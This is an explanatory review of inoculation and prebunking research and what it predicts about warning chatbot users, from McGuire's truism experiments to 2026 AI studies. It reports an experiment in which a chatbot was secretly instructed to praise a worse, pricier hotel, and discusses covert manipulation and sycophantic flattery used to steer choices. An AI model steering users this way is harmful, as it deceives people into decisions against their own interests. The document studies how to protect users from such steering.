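# Inoculation theory and advance warnings for AI users: what prebunking research predicts about manipulated and inaccurate model outputs

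## What is an inoculation, and how does it differ from a warning, a label or a correction?

Inoculation theory is an account of how people come to resist persuasion, set out by the American social psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s. He proposed that people hold on to a belief better under attack if they have already met a weak version of the attack and seen someone answer it. From about 2017, psychologists applied the idea to online misinformation under the name prebunking. Most experiments testing related messages on people talking to AI chatbots date from 2026. The practical question is whether it helps to tell people, before they ask a chatbot for advice, that the advice may be slanted or wrong.

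How well an advance message protects AI users depends a good deal on what it says. The terminology is confusing because researchers use "inoculation", "prebunking" and "warning" for different messages, and sometimes for the same one.

### From vaccine to message

A vaccine puts a weakened virus into the body, which responds by making antibodies that help it fight the real virus later. McGuire thought attitudes could work in much the same way. As Compton, Jackson and Dimmock explain in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (2016), the vaccine corresponds to a message that raises arguments against what the reader believes and then rebuts them, and the antibodies correspond to the reader's own counterarguments.

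According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, the challenge in an inoculation must be too weak to change the person's mind but strong enough to trigger a defence, such as more critical thinking. Writers can pair a serious argument with a rebuttal, so that the argument is already weakened when it reaches the reader, or they can choose a silly example. A well-known set of 90-second videos uses the second approach. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a website on communication and development, each video opens with a forewarning, then refutes a manipulation technique, and only then shows a "microdose" of the technique in a humorous, made-up example with no politics in it.

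An inoculation message needs both threat and refutational preemption to work. In this literature, threat means only the recipient's sense that a belief, or their judgement, is open to attack. It motivates them to prepare a defence, and it doesn't require an actual danger or a menacing tone. Refutational preemption is the part of the message that provides material for that defence, by stating an expected argument or technique and answering it in advance. *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda* (2024) distinguishes forewarning and refutation, which are features of a text, from threat and counterarguing, which are the responses the text should produce in the reader. Anyone can check a text for a forewarning, but they can't tell from the text alone whether a reader felt threatened.

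The usual way to raise threat is a forewarning, a notice that persuasion or error is coming. Counterarguments also raise some threat, since the reader learns that the other side has a case, but *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024) reports that an explicit forewarning tends to be more effective. More threat does not reliably bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) suggests treating threat as a threshold, where the message has to raise enough to start the defence, but extra alarm beyond that point may add nothing.

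*Vaccination against misinformation* describes threat as necessary but not sufficient for resistance. This is the theoretical reason for not calling a warning alone an inoculation. Such a warning gives people a motive to defend themselves but no means of doing so.

McGuire's theory fits AI advice a little awkwardly because it starts from an established attitude, the "healthy" state that the vaccine protects. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel has no attitude to the hotels yet. An attack would target their judgement, meaning how they get from an answer to a choice, so the definition of threat above includes judgement as well as belief. People may not feel as much alarm about their judgement as about a conviction they have held for years.

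### Claims and techniques, reading and doing

An issue-based inoculation refutes particular claims in advance. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association's consensus statement (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), gives a template that combines a forewarning that people may try to manipulate the reader "by saying X" with the reply that "this is not true, because Y". A technique-based inoculation instead teaches people to recognize a trick that can turn up on any subject, such as the false dilemma, scapegoating or an appeal to outrage.

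Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter (2023) argue in *Countering Misinformation* that issue-based messages may work better when the sender knows which falsehood people will encounter, while technique-based messages apply more widely but are less specific. They also say that an inoculation may not work well if it differs too much from the misinformation a person later encounters.

A message prepared in advance can rarely rebut the exact claim a chatbot will make, because the model writes a fresh answer for each user and adapts it to what the user has just typed. The message can instead describe manipulation techniques, but someone has to choose which ones. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) uses five manipulative patterns. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adopts an existing list of 17 tactics and groups them under emotional,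 cognitive and social pressure. In interviews with 12 people who tried the prototype, the three groups were easier to take in than all 17 tactics at once. An advance briefing has the same problem, and it also has to be short enough that people will read it before they start typing.

Researchers also distinguish passive from active inoculation. In passive inoculation, recipients are given the refutation in a text or video. In active inoculation, under the standard definition, they produce it themselves. Many interventions called "active", however, are games. In the best-known one, *Bad News*, the player plays a would-be "fake news tycoon" and learns six manipulation techniques by using them. Seeing how the techniques work is supposed to help the player resist them. The term "active" is therefore used both for writing a rebuttal and for practising manipulation, which are quite different exercises.

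### Where the published schemes put it

Anyone who goes looking for the evidence on inoculation will find it filed under several headings.

In 2024 Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues published a toolbox of nine types of individual-level intervention against misinformation, meaning measures that act on people rather than on platforms or laws. Inoculation is one of the nine. Researchers from 25 institutions contributed, drawing on 81 papers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024). The Communication Initiative's *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation* groups the interventions by what they target, with nudges aimed at behaviour, boosts and educational measures at competence, and refutation strategies at belief. A type may fall under more than one category, and inoculation seems to, since it trains a skill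 by refuting something. In the version of the toolbox's diagram that The Decision Lab describes in *The Misinformation Mitigation Toolbox*, lateral reading (checking what other sites report about a source) and media-literacy tips are the only types classed solely as boosts.

Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter sort interventions into boosting, nudging, debunking and automated content labelling, though they admit that the sorting is "inevitably somewhat artificial" and that the categories overlap. They put inoculation under boosting, next to critical thinking and media literacy. A boost, in the definition they borrow from a 2017 paper by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, improves people's competence to make their own choices, and people remain free to ignore it. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig's *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) applies the idea to online environments and counts resilience to manipulation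 among the competences worth building. *From emergence to amplification* (2026) still groups inoculation under boosting, as part of a set of terms it takes from earlier work.

A third scheme treats inoculation as separate from boosting. Ziemer and Rothmund (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Misinformation Countermeasures*, searched the literature up to October 2021 and classified 375 interventions from 176 papers. Fact-checking made up 62.1 per cent of them, boosting 14.9, nudging 10.1, inoculation 6.1 and identity management 1.6; the rest were mixtures. Identity management includes, for instance, having people reflect on a value they hold dear so that unwelcome facts feel less like an attack. The categories differ largely in timing. Boosts typically come before people meet misinformation, nudges arrive with it, and fact-checks follow. Flags, the "disputed" tags that platforms attach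 to posts, don't fit this pattern. Ziemer and Rothmund count them as fact-checking, which by their own definition comes afterwards, but readers see a flag at the same time as the post.

The map's inoculation category holds 23 interventions. Only four are classic inoculations, with both a forewarning and a refutation. Another 11 teach persuasive strategies, most of them through games. The remaining eight, about a third of the category, are warnings without a refutation.

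In the APA statement, van der Linden and colleagues use prebunking as the broader term for any intervention meant to stop people from believing misinformation in the first place. Inoculation is the prebunking method that researchers use most often. Debunking comes after exposure, so timing separates it from prebunking. But the statement later describes prebunking interventions as boosts, which reintroduces competence as a second criterion.

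These schemes classify some interventions differently. For example, before people read a misleading petition, they might get a short lesson on how many climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Ziemer and Rothmund classify this lesson as a boost, under knowledge enhancement, and it would be prebunking under the APA's definition because of its timing. Roozenbeek and his co-authors group media literacy courses with inoculation, whereas *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* separates the two on the grounds that only inoculation works through threat. A warning on its own is a kind of inoculation in one scheme, a content label in another, and half of an inoculation under the APA's definition.

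These disagreements are about definitions, but they affect any review that combines results. A review of "inoculation studies" that followed Ziemer and Rothmund's map would include bare warnings, while one that followed the APA's definition would exclude them, so the two could report different effects for what looks like the same treatment. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) notes that the word "prebunking" has broadened in the same way, and that many people now use it for warnings and labels that lack the core parts of an inoculation.

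### Three questions

Neither timing nor content alone is enough to identify an inoculation. A forewarning also comes before the audience meets the falsehood, and a correction can contain nearly the same elements as an inoculation. The Debunking Handbook, a guide that a group of researchers published in 2020, recommends that a correction begin with the fact, warn the audience that a falsehood is coming, explain how the falsehood misleads, and finish with the fact again. Such a message is a correction because the audience has already met the falsehood.

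So a usable test has to ask about both:

1. Does the message come before exposure?
2. Does it contain a weakened example of the persuasion to come?
3. Does it refute that example?

A message is an inoculation if the answer to all three questions is yes. Prebunking, in the broad sense, requires only a yes to the first question and the aim of protecting people. The test leaves out threat, which is half of the theory, because threat is something the reader feels and the test is for assessing texts. The test also doesn't require an explicit forewarning. Ziemer and Rothmund point out that many inoculation studies don't include one, and a refuted counterargument can raise some threat on its own.

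### A hotel in Paris

Suppose someone is about to ask a chatbot where to stay in Paris, as participants did in the *AI Watchdog* experiment. They planned a week's trip with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At the sixth turn, the model received a hidden instruction to describe one hotel warmly, in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and to give the other exactly one plain sentence. The hotels were real and close to each other. The favoured one, Hotel A, had a lower Google rating and a higher price per night, which participants could check by following a link.

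Here are six messages that such a person might get.

A standing disclaimer sits under the text box at all times, whatever the user asks: "This assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information."

A forewarning appears just before the user types: "The assistant may favour one hotel over another for reasons that have nothing to do with your trip."

A full inoculation appears at the same moment and takes longer to read: "Chatbots sometimes push one product without telling you. A common trick is to describe one choice warmly and at length, and the other briefly and flatly. A longer, warmer description isn't evidence that a product is better. Here is an example with umbrellas: 'The Baron is a beautiful, elegant umbrella that you will love carrying on even the greyest days. The Plain is a basic umbrella.' You still don't know which one keeps the rain off. If you notice this when you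 ask about hotels, you can ask for the rating and price of both."

A just-in-time warning appears beneath the slanted answer: "This answer describes one hotel in three warm sentences and the other in one plain sentence. Would you choose the same hotel if the descriptions were swapped?"

An "AI-generated" label consists of those words, on a card before the chat or a banner above it.

The user gets a correction the next day: "Yesterday's answer described Hotel A as a boutique gem, but guests rate it lower than Hotel B and it costs more per night."

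| Message | Before exposure? | Weakened example? | Example refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Yes | No | No |
| Forewarning | Yes | No | No |
| Full inoculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Just-in-time warning | No | No, it points at the real thing | In part |
| "AI-generated" label | Yes | No | No |
| Later correction | No | No, it repeats the real thing | Yes |

The umbrella message is passive and technique-based. An issue-based version would have to name Hotel A, so its writer would need to know in advance what the chatbot will recommend. An active version might ask the user to write the slanted umbrella advertisement and then find the fault in it.

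The disclaimer, the forewarning and the label get the same answers to the three questions, but they tell the user different things. The disclaimer is about error, the forewarning about motive and the label about source. Law has so far concentrated on source. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a label with a forewarning. One group of participants saw an "AI-generated" card. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The longer card is unusually detailed, but it is still a forewarning because it contains no rebuttal.

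The just-in-time warning is the hardest to classify because it comes after the slanted answer has had a chance to persuade the user but before the user books. It may also affect how the user judges later answers. A user who has seen the warning about the hotel may look harder at the restaurant the chatbot recommends ten minutes later. For that later answer, the warning works as preparation, with a full-strength example instead of a weakened one. Since the same warning can come after one answer and before another, it is sensible to classify it by the answer that triggered it.

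If we apply the test to what participants saw instead of to the papers' terms, several recent AI studies are closer to tests of warnings than of inoculation. Smith and colleagues ask whether disclosures can "inoculate" users, but their interface points out manipulative tactics during the conversation, so its notices are just-in-time warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compare just-in-time warnings with a briefing they reasonably call prebunking, since participants read it before they began. By their description, the briefing defined the five patterns, and one group also drafted a manipulative message of its own, which adds rehearsal. They mention no refuted example, so their prebunking results tell us more about forewarning than about inoculation in McGuire's sense. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, accurately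 call their message a warning. It says in a few sentences that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the answers may present one side of an issue, and it includes no worked example.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) uses the term loosely when it suggests that repeated exposure to AI-generated content on a testing platform may itself be a form of "cognitive inoculation". Exposure without refutation fails the third question, and if the content is at full strength, it fails the second too. In the vaccine analogy, that is closer to catching the disease than to being vaccinated. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) is closer to the theory. It argues that AI literacy requires people to experience AI systems' failures as well as know about them. This argument favors the active form of inoculation, but experiments are needed to show whether that form protects better.

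Developers also put warnings and refuted examples into language models' prompts or training data to make the models harder to mislead. This differs from inoculating people because it targets a model's behaviour rather than a person's judgement.

### What the message is supposed to protect against

The hotel answer is a manipulated output, meaning an AI answer shaped to move the user towards a goal that is not the user's own. The cause may be an operator's instruction, a commercial interest or an unplanned side effect of training. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation a little more narrowly, as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. They contrast it with persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person is able to weigh.

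The tighter definition is odd for research on warnings, because a good forewarning reveals the objective and so would end the "manipulation" even if the user still booked the worse hotel. The broader definition covers the steering whether or not anyone has disclosed it. It also doesn't require the user to work out who planned it, which is usually impossible from within a chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues likewise accept that these patterns can arise whether or not anyone designed them.

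Van der Linden and colleagues similarly identify misinformation in general by signs of manipulation in the content, rather than by the author's intent or fact-checkers' verdicts. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every word was accurate, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused the death. The hotel answer can mislead in the same way, even if Hotel A really is a boutique gem and every sentence in the answer is true.

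A convenient measure for manipulated output is the compliance rate, the share of steered decisions in which the user picks what the AI favoured. Each participant in the *AI Watchdog* study met ten steered turns over two tasks and made a decision after each one. Some people will have picked the favoured option for their own reasons, so a compliance rate means little without the rate in an unwarned group for comparison.

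An honest error differs from manipulation because it serves nobody and involves no technique to expose. If the chatbot gives the wrong price for Hotel B by mistake, the umbrella message would not help, since a wrong price looks exactly like a right one. The user has to check the price elsewhere. Orchinik and Rand make this distinction in their warning, which acknowledges that models "sometimes make honest mistakes" before it discusses motives. In practice, the distinction can blur. The *AI Watchdog* classifier's category for harmful answers included any false statement presented as fact, whatever the reason for it.

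Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, pushes users further in a direction they have already chosen. If a user writes that Hotel A looks lovely and the chatbot agrees, the agreement strengthens the user's existing preference and need not serve any outside goal. One likely source is training that rewards answers people like. Researchers often count sycophancy as manipulation, and sometimes it is. In the *AI Watchdog* script, the sycophantic turn paired a compliment on the user's taste with a suggestion that participants then had to accept or decline, so the flattery was used to influence their choice. Plain agreement with no suggestion attached would need a different warning, because "Be careful when it pushes a product" doesn't help a user when the chatbot is only repeating the user's own opinion in better prose.

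AI-written text in a news feed is even further removed, because the reader did not ask for it, cannot question it, and may not know that a machine wrote it. A label naming the source could tell this reader something new, whereas someone who has just opened a chatbot presumably knows what they are talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore limit their conclusions to direct conversations with chatbots and treat the usefulness of labels in feeds as a separate question.

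## What did McGuire and his successors find about resistance to persuasion?

McGuire first tested his theory on what he called cultural truisms, which Fransen (2023) defines as beliefs that people in a society widely share and do not question. The best-known experiments used four about health: everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis early, penicillin has almost always been of great benefit, people should brush their teeth after every meal if they can, and everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. According to Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, at least 75 per cent of the students McGuire surveyed marked such statements 15 on a 15-point scale, the strongest agreement possible.

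The choice followed from the vaccine analogy, which requires a patient who has never been exposed to the disease. McGuire assumed that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so they stay confident but vulnerable, like someone raised in a germ-free room who looks healthy until the first virus gets in. They have no motive to defend a belief that seems safe, and no practice in defending it. Inoculation is supposed to provide both.

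People may be less helpless about truisms than this account suggests. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, describes a pilot study in which psychology students had five minutes to write arguments against truisms and against more disputed statements. They averaged between two and three arguments per statement, with no significant difference between the two kinds. But Foster did not rate the arguments' quality or ask the students to rebut them, and McGuire thought rebuttal was the skill people lacked. The exercise also moved the students' opinions towards the arguments they had written, which suggests that the truisms were fairly easy to unsettle.

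### Chest X-rays and toothbrushes

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, describes one experiment in detail. The 168 participants, all students at the University of Illinois, attended a two-hour session and were told they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing government officials. They read passages of about 600 words, with five minutes for each, and underlined the most important clause in every paragraph. Some passages defended a truism and others attacked one, and the underlining task disguised their purpose.

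A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief. One defence of yearly check-ups, for example, argued that they catch illness early and reduce epidemics. A refutational defence named two objections, for example that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors, and rebutted each in detail. The attack developed two objections at length and presented them as the findings of modern research. In some conditions the student had just seen these objections refuted, while in others they were new, such as the claim that regular check-ups encourage hypochondria.

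Each student got a different combination of messages for each truism, and some got no message about one of them. All the students then rated four statements about each truism. The table gives the mean belief, out of 15, when the defence came before the attack.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 9.94 (any attack) | 9.94 (any attack) |
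| Supportive only | 13.48 | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Without a defence, the attack took 2.5 points off the belief. The supportive defence strengthened the belief most before any attack, but afterwards the students who had read it were not reliably better off than those who had read no defence. The refutational defence did not strengthen the belief directly, yet it almost cancelled an attack that used the same arguments. Some of the means rest on as few as 24 ratings, so the smaller differences in the table don't deserve much weight. The reversal between the two defences is harder to dismiss, and McGuire called the supportive kind a "paper tiger". Asking people how sure they feel just after a protective message is therefore a poor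 way to find out whether it will protect them.

McGuire also ran the experiment with the attack first. He expected this order to work better because he thought an attack would shock students into taking the defence seriously, but the order made little difference. When the refutation addressed the same arguments as the attack, belief was 12.16 with the refutation first and 12.31 with it second. This result counts against the idea that inoculation's main advantage is its timing. However, the students read everything in one sitting, and McGuire suspected that order might matter more if days separated the messages.

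### How far the umbrella reaches

Inoculation researchers often claim "umbrella" protection, meaning that refuting a few arguments also protects people against arguments the message never mentioned. This would be valuable in a message about chatbots, since its writer can't know what the chatbot will argue.

The experiment in the table does not support it. When the attack used new arguments, students who had read only a refutation ended at 9.96, almost the same as the 9.94 for students with no defence.

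The claim comes from a companion experiment by Papageorgis and McGuire, also published in 1961, which tested whether refuting some counterarguments would give more general protection. The crucial difference was that a week passed between the defence and the attack. In the figures Vinson reports, the attack alone cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different arguments ended at 8.70, so the defence had prevented about two-fifths of the loss. They did not differ significantly from students who had read refutations of the arguments used in the attack.

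McGuire attributed the discrepancy to the time people need to prepare. People who learn that a truism has critics have a reason to look for supporting arguments, but finding them takes a while because they have never needed any. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a time after the refutation and then fade as the motive faded. The double defences in the table give his explanation some indirect support. Students who read supporting arguments as well as a refutation didn't have to find their own, and they resisted new arguments almost as well as familiar ones (means of 11.47 and 11.87, averaged over both orders of attack and defence).

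Still, comparing separate experiments gives only weak evidence about delay. The undefended students lost 2.5 points in one experiment and 7.5 in the other, so the experiments differed in more than the delay. Vinson describes another McGuire experiment, from 1964, again with no delay. Refuting the same arguments reduced the effect of the attack by about 60 per cent, and refuting different ones by about 30 per cent, but the attack was so mild that neither defence was significantly better than none.

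If McGuire was right about preparation time, a briefing that people read seconds before opening a chatbot is badly timed, because they will meet unfamiliar arguments before they can prepare for them. Adding supporting facts to the briefing might help, as it did with the truisms.

The umbrella is also smaller than the name suggests. In these experiments it covered other arguments against the same belief. For example, a student who had read a defence of annual check-ups was better able to resist a new argument against them. A technique-based inoculation has to do more, since it must also work on subjects people have never thought about.

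### Writing your own defence

McGuire expected practice to matter, so he also compared reading a defence with writing one. In the active version of the refutational defence, students received a truism, a one-sentence argument against it and space to write an answer. Reading worked better when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, although writing did relatively better against new ones.

The students' writing helps explain this. As Foster recounts, about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none, and those who had an outline mostly reworded it. The experiment therefore compared a finished refutation with a few lines by someone who had never considered the question. That comparison is fair if the practical choice is between giving people a refutation and asking them to write one without help. It is less informative about the modern games that researchers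 call active inoculation, since a game supplies the material and gives the player feedback.

### Threat and counterarguing

The proposed mechanism is that threat motivates readers to rehearse answers to the other side and collect more of them before the real attack. The early experiments mostly measured only the final belief, which could result from quite different processes.

In the experiment with the week's delay, the researchers tried to measure how inoculation worked. Vinson reports that undefended students rated the credibility of the attack at 53.69 out of 70, while both refutational groups rated it significantly lower, in the mid-forties. The evidence that inoculated students had rehearsed counterarguments was much weaker. They listed slightly more arguments of their own against the attack than undefended students did, but the difference was not significant. High school teachers with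 no training in the task rated the quality of the arguments at an average of 3.19 on a five-point scale, against 3.01 without a defence. These results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, in which a refutation makes the whole opposing case seem less credible and the reader doesn't need to rehearse anything.

Later researchers, prominently Michael Pfau in the 1990s and 2000s, measured threat and counterarguing with questionnaires. Some of this work supports McGuire. In a 2018 survey experiment, Braddock (2024) showed 357 people left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda, in most cases after an inoculation message. Inoculated participants reported more counterarguing than the others (4.09 against 3.34), found the extremist group less credible (46.77 against 56.51) and were less willing to support it (35.41 against 44.96). The message evidently affected all three measures, but these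 differences can't establish that counterarguing caused the other two effects, since doubting a group could just as well lead someone to argue with its propaganda.

Counterarguments can also be emotional. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022) note in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research* that people produce emotional rebuttals less often than reasoned ones, but that the emotional ones are strong.

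Inoculation messages can also raise threat without protecting people. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested messages meant to help people keep their New Year resolutions. The messages raised threat on the conventional measure, but they did not improve people's attitude to the resolution, their confidence or their intention to keep it. One possible reason is that the conventional measure records how threatening the prospect of an attack feels, rather than how motivated someone is to defend against it. In 2017 Banas and Richards proposed measuring that motivation directly. This seems sensible, although it also makes the older null results easier to explain away.

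### Half a century of experiments, averaged

Banas and Rains pooled the experimental literature in a 2010 meta-analysis. They expressed the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, to compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Inoculation messages had an average advantage of 0.43 over no message. They also beat supportive messages, as McGuire had found with the truisms.

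The umbrella claim held up better here than in McGuire's table. Refuting the same arguments and refuting different ones were equally effective on average.

The evidence did not support the theory's predictions about when inoculation should work best. Studies with more threat did not find significantly more resistance, and neither did studies on subjects that mattered more to the participants, although involvement is supposed to motivate people to defend their views. McGuire had expected protection to rise before it fell, but resistance was about the same for immediate and moderately delayed attacks and declined only after about two weeks.

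Comparing whole studies is an imprecise way to test a mechanism. If nearly all the messages studied raise a similar amount of threat, a meta-analysis can't easily detect what more threat would do. Even so, after Banas and Rains, there was good evidence that inoculation worked, at least in experiments, but much weaker evidence that it worked for the reasons McGuire gave.

### What a warning does without a refutation

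Research on forewarning developed alongside inoculation research and suggests that bare warnings work better than McGuire thought. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) carried out two meta-analyses of experiments in which researchers warned people, no more than 15 minutes ahead, that a message against their views was coming. Wood and Quinn left out inoculation studies, so their results come from warnings without a refutation.

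Across 17 comparisons, people who had been warned moved less towards the message than people who had not. The average *d* was −0.38, with negative values indicating resistance. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies also found that warnings reduce persuasion.

That is close to the 0.43 that Banas and Rains found for complete inoculations. But the two figures come from different experiments, with different subjects and delays, and the forewarning studies delivered their messages within minutes, so the similarity doesn't show that the refutation adds almost nothing. The averages alone also don't support the claim that a refutation is essential. That claim needs experiments that compare the two treatments directly.

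The messages still persuaded people who had been warned. In the seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that a warning makes people think about the issue in advance and come up with arguments for their own side, so they can do for themselves what an inoculation message would have done. In two experiments, which Wood and Quinn include, students learned the topic and position of an expert's upcoming message and listed their thoughts before receiving it. In each experiment, the warning and message together moved students away from the expert's position, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation compared with students who had received neither.

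Much of the wider evidence fits the idea that the protection comes from thinking. Across six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people personally, Wood and Quinn found that warnings produced strong resistance when it mattered (−0.92) and none when it didn't (−0.01). For students, a topic that matters might be a new exam requirement that would apply to them immediately instead of years later. The resistance disappeared when experimenters kept people busy with an unrelated task between the warning and the message, although only three studies tested this.

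Another explanation is reactance, the urge to push back when somebody threatens one's freedom to decide. It predicts that warnings of persuasive intent will be especially powerful, whatever the subject. But warnings of intent alone produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as warnings that gave only the topic and position (−0.42).

McGuire's pessimism about bare warnings may have been justified for truisms. In Wood and Quinn's data, a 1962 experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis produced an effect of −0.02, essentially zero. The experiment had 24 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result makes sense if people had no arguments to call on.

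In the other meta-analysis, when researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved towards the position they expected to hear, by 0.37. The shift was large when the warning named an expert as the source (0.71) and absent when it named a peer (−0.04). It mostly disappeared if the experimenter said that the message had been cancelled. Wood and Quinn interpret the shift as a way of protecting one's self-image, since someone who already half agrees can't feel gullible for being persuaded later. The shift did not seem to last once the message had arrived. Designers might still consider that warning users about a chatbot's great persuasive power could move them towards what they expect it to say.

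A third account, from consumer research, is Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and salespeople operate, and that a tactic's meaning changes when they recognize it. For example, a customer trying on a coat may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she notices that it comes just before the price. She may then discount the compliment, or decide that the coat is worth buying anyway. The model therefore predicts a more informed response to persuasion, which will often but not always be resistance.

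In the Paris example, the user is warned that the assistant may favour one hotel for reasons unrelated to the trip. Inoculation theory predicts that this warning will give little protection, because the user has a reason to be careful but no practice in answering a sales pitch. Petty and Cacioppo's account predicts more protection if the choice matters to the user and they have time to think. Both conditions could easily hold for someone spending their own money. However, the students in the 1977 experiments had an opinion to defend and could find arguments for it, whereas the hotel user starts without a favourite and may know nothing about either hotel.

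According to the persuasion knowledge model, the warning should work if the user can connect it with something in the answer, such as the suspiciously warm description of Hotel A. People have had only a few years to learn how chatbots persuade, compared with decades for salespeople. A warning that names the tactic, even without a refutation, should therefore work better than one that mentions only a motive.

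Experiments can separate these predictions. Results favour McGuire if adding a refutation greatly improves a warning, the account based on thinking if a distracting task removes the benefit, and the persuasion knowledge model if naming the tactic produces most of the benefit. A study that compares one warning with no warning can show that the warning helps, but all three accounts can usually explain that result after the fact.

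### From toothbrushing to unfamiliar headlines

Before psychologists could use inoculation against misinformation, they had to take it well beyond the conditions of the original experiments.

One change McGuire's successors made was to study contested beliefs instead of truisms. McGuire doubted that all his findings would apply to such beliefs. People who hold a controversial opinion already know that it has opponents, so they might make good use of supporting arguments without needing a refutation to alarm them. They might even avoid a refutational message because it would remind them how strong the other side is.

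Early tests on contested issues were more encouraging than McGuire had expected. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) tried the defences on a controversial issue in marketing. All of them gave some protection, including the supportive kind that had failed with truisms, but refutation worked better. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, also found support for inoculation when people had to defend a contested belief in a group. During the 1988 American presidential campaign, Pfau and his colleagues tested messages that answered attacks on a candidate in advance. The results were comparable whether the messages refuted the same attacks that people later saw or different ones.

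On contested issues, unlike truisms, some of the audience already holds the view that the message is meant to guard against. For them, the message is an attempt at persuasion. Researchers now call this "therapeutic" inoculation, by analogy with treating people who already have the disease. The analogy is rather loose here, though the messages may still work.

The other change was from protecting people's existing attitudes to helping them judge unfamiliar content. McGuire knew what each student was supposed to believe, and he counted the treatment as a success if that belief didn't change. In a typical misinformation experiment, participants rate the reliability of headlines or posts they haven't seen before. They have no settled opinion to protect, so the treatment has to improve their judgement, and researchers can't measure its success by whether participants changed their minds.

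One of McGuire's four truisms, that healthy people should have a chest X-ray every year, turned out to be poor advice, and doctors later abandoned the practice. By his measure, students who held on to that belief were just as successful as students who held on to their belief in brushing their teeth. Some of the unfamiliar claims people read in the news or in a chatbot's answers will be true, and resisting those is a mistake.

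## How well does prebunking work against misinformation in controlled experiments?

In early experiments on climate misinformation, as in McGuire's work, the researchers knew what they wanted people to believe. About 97 per cent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The public puts the figure at 57 to 67 per cent, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017). The belief was true but far from a truism, and many participants didn't hold it yet. A message about it had to inform people as well as protect them against misinformation, so it can be hard to tell whether the information or the protection produced a good result.

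### Petitions and cigarette advertisements

The Oregon Petition lists more than 31,000 people with science degrees who deny that greenhouse gas emissions are disrupting the climate. A bachelor's degree in any science is enough to sign, and over 99 per cent of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, used the petition to try to weaken people's belief in the scientific consensus on climate change. According to Cook and colleagues, acceptance of climate change did not rise significantly when people read both the true consensus figure and the petition. It did rise when the consensus figure came with an explanation of the petition's misleading technique.

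Cook and his co-authors then ran two experiments in the United States. The first had 714 participants, and the misinformation was a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian scientists equal space. The second had 392 participants and used text from the petition's website as the misinformation. The inoculations took their examples from the tobacco industry. One explained how cigarette companies had staged a scientific debate to confuse the public, and the other showed an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for Lucky Strikes. Neither mentioned the text that participants were about to read, so both were technique-based, even though they defended a single belief.

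The table gives participants' average estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree, in per cent.

| What participants read | Balanced article | Oregon Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9 | 54.5 |
| Misinformation only | 63.5 | 44.5 |
| Inoculation, then misinformation | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Consensus figure, then misinformation | 86.1 | Not tested |
| Consensus figure and inoculation, then misinformation | 83.9 | Not tested |
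| Inoculation only | Not tested | 50.4 |

In the first experiment, the misinformation article lowered estimates of the scientific consensus by only about five points, and the inoculation cancelled that effect. Stating the consensus figure raised estimates far more, and adding the inoculation didn't raise them further. But people who read the figure had just been given the answer, so their high estimates may show little more than memory. Effects on acceptance of human-caused warming were weaker. The three groups that read a protective message averaged between 3.46 and 3.53, compared with 3.25 for the group that read only the misinformation, and neither the consensus figure nor the inoculation had a statistically significant effect on this measure.

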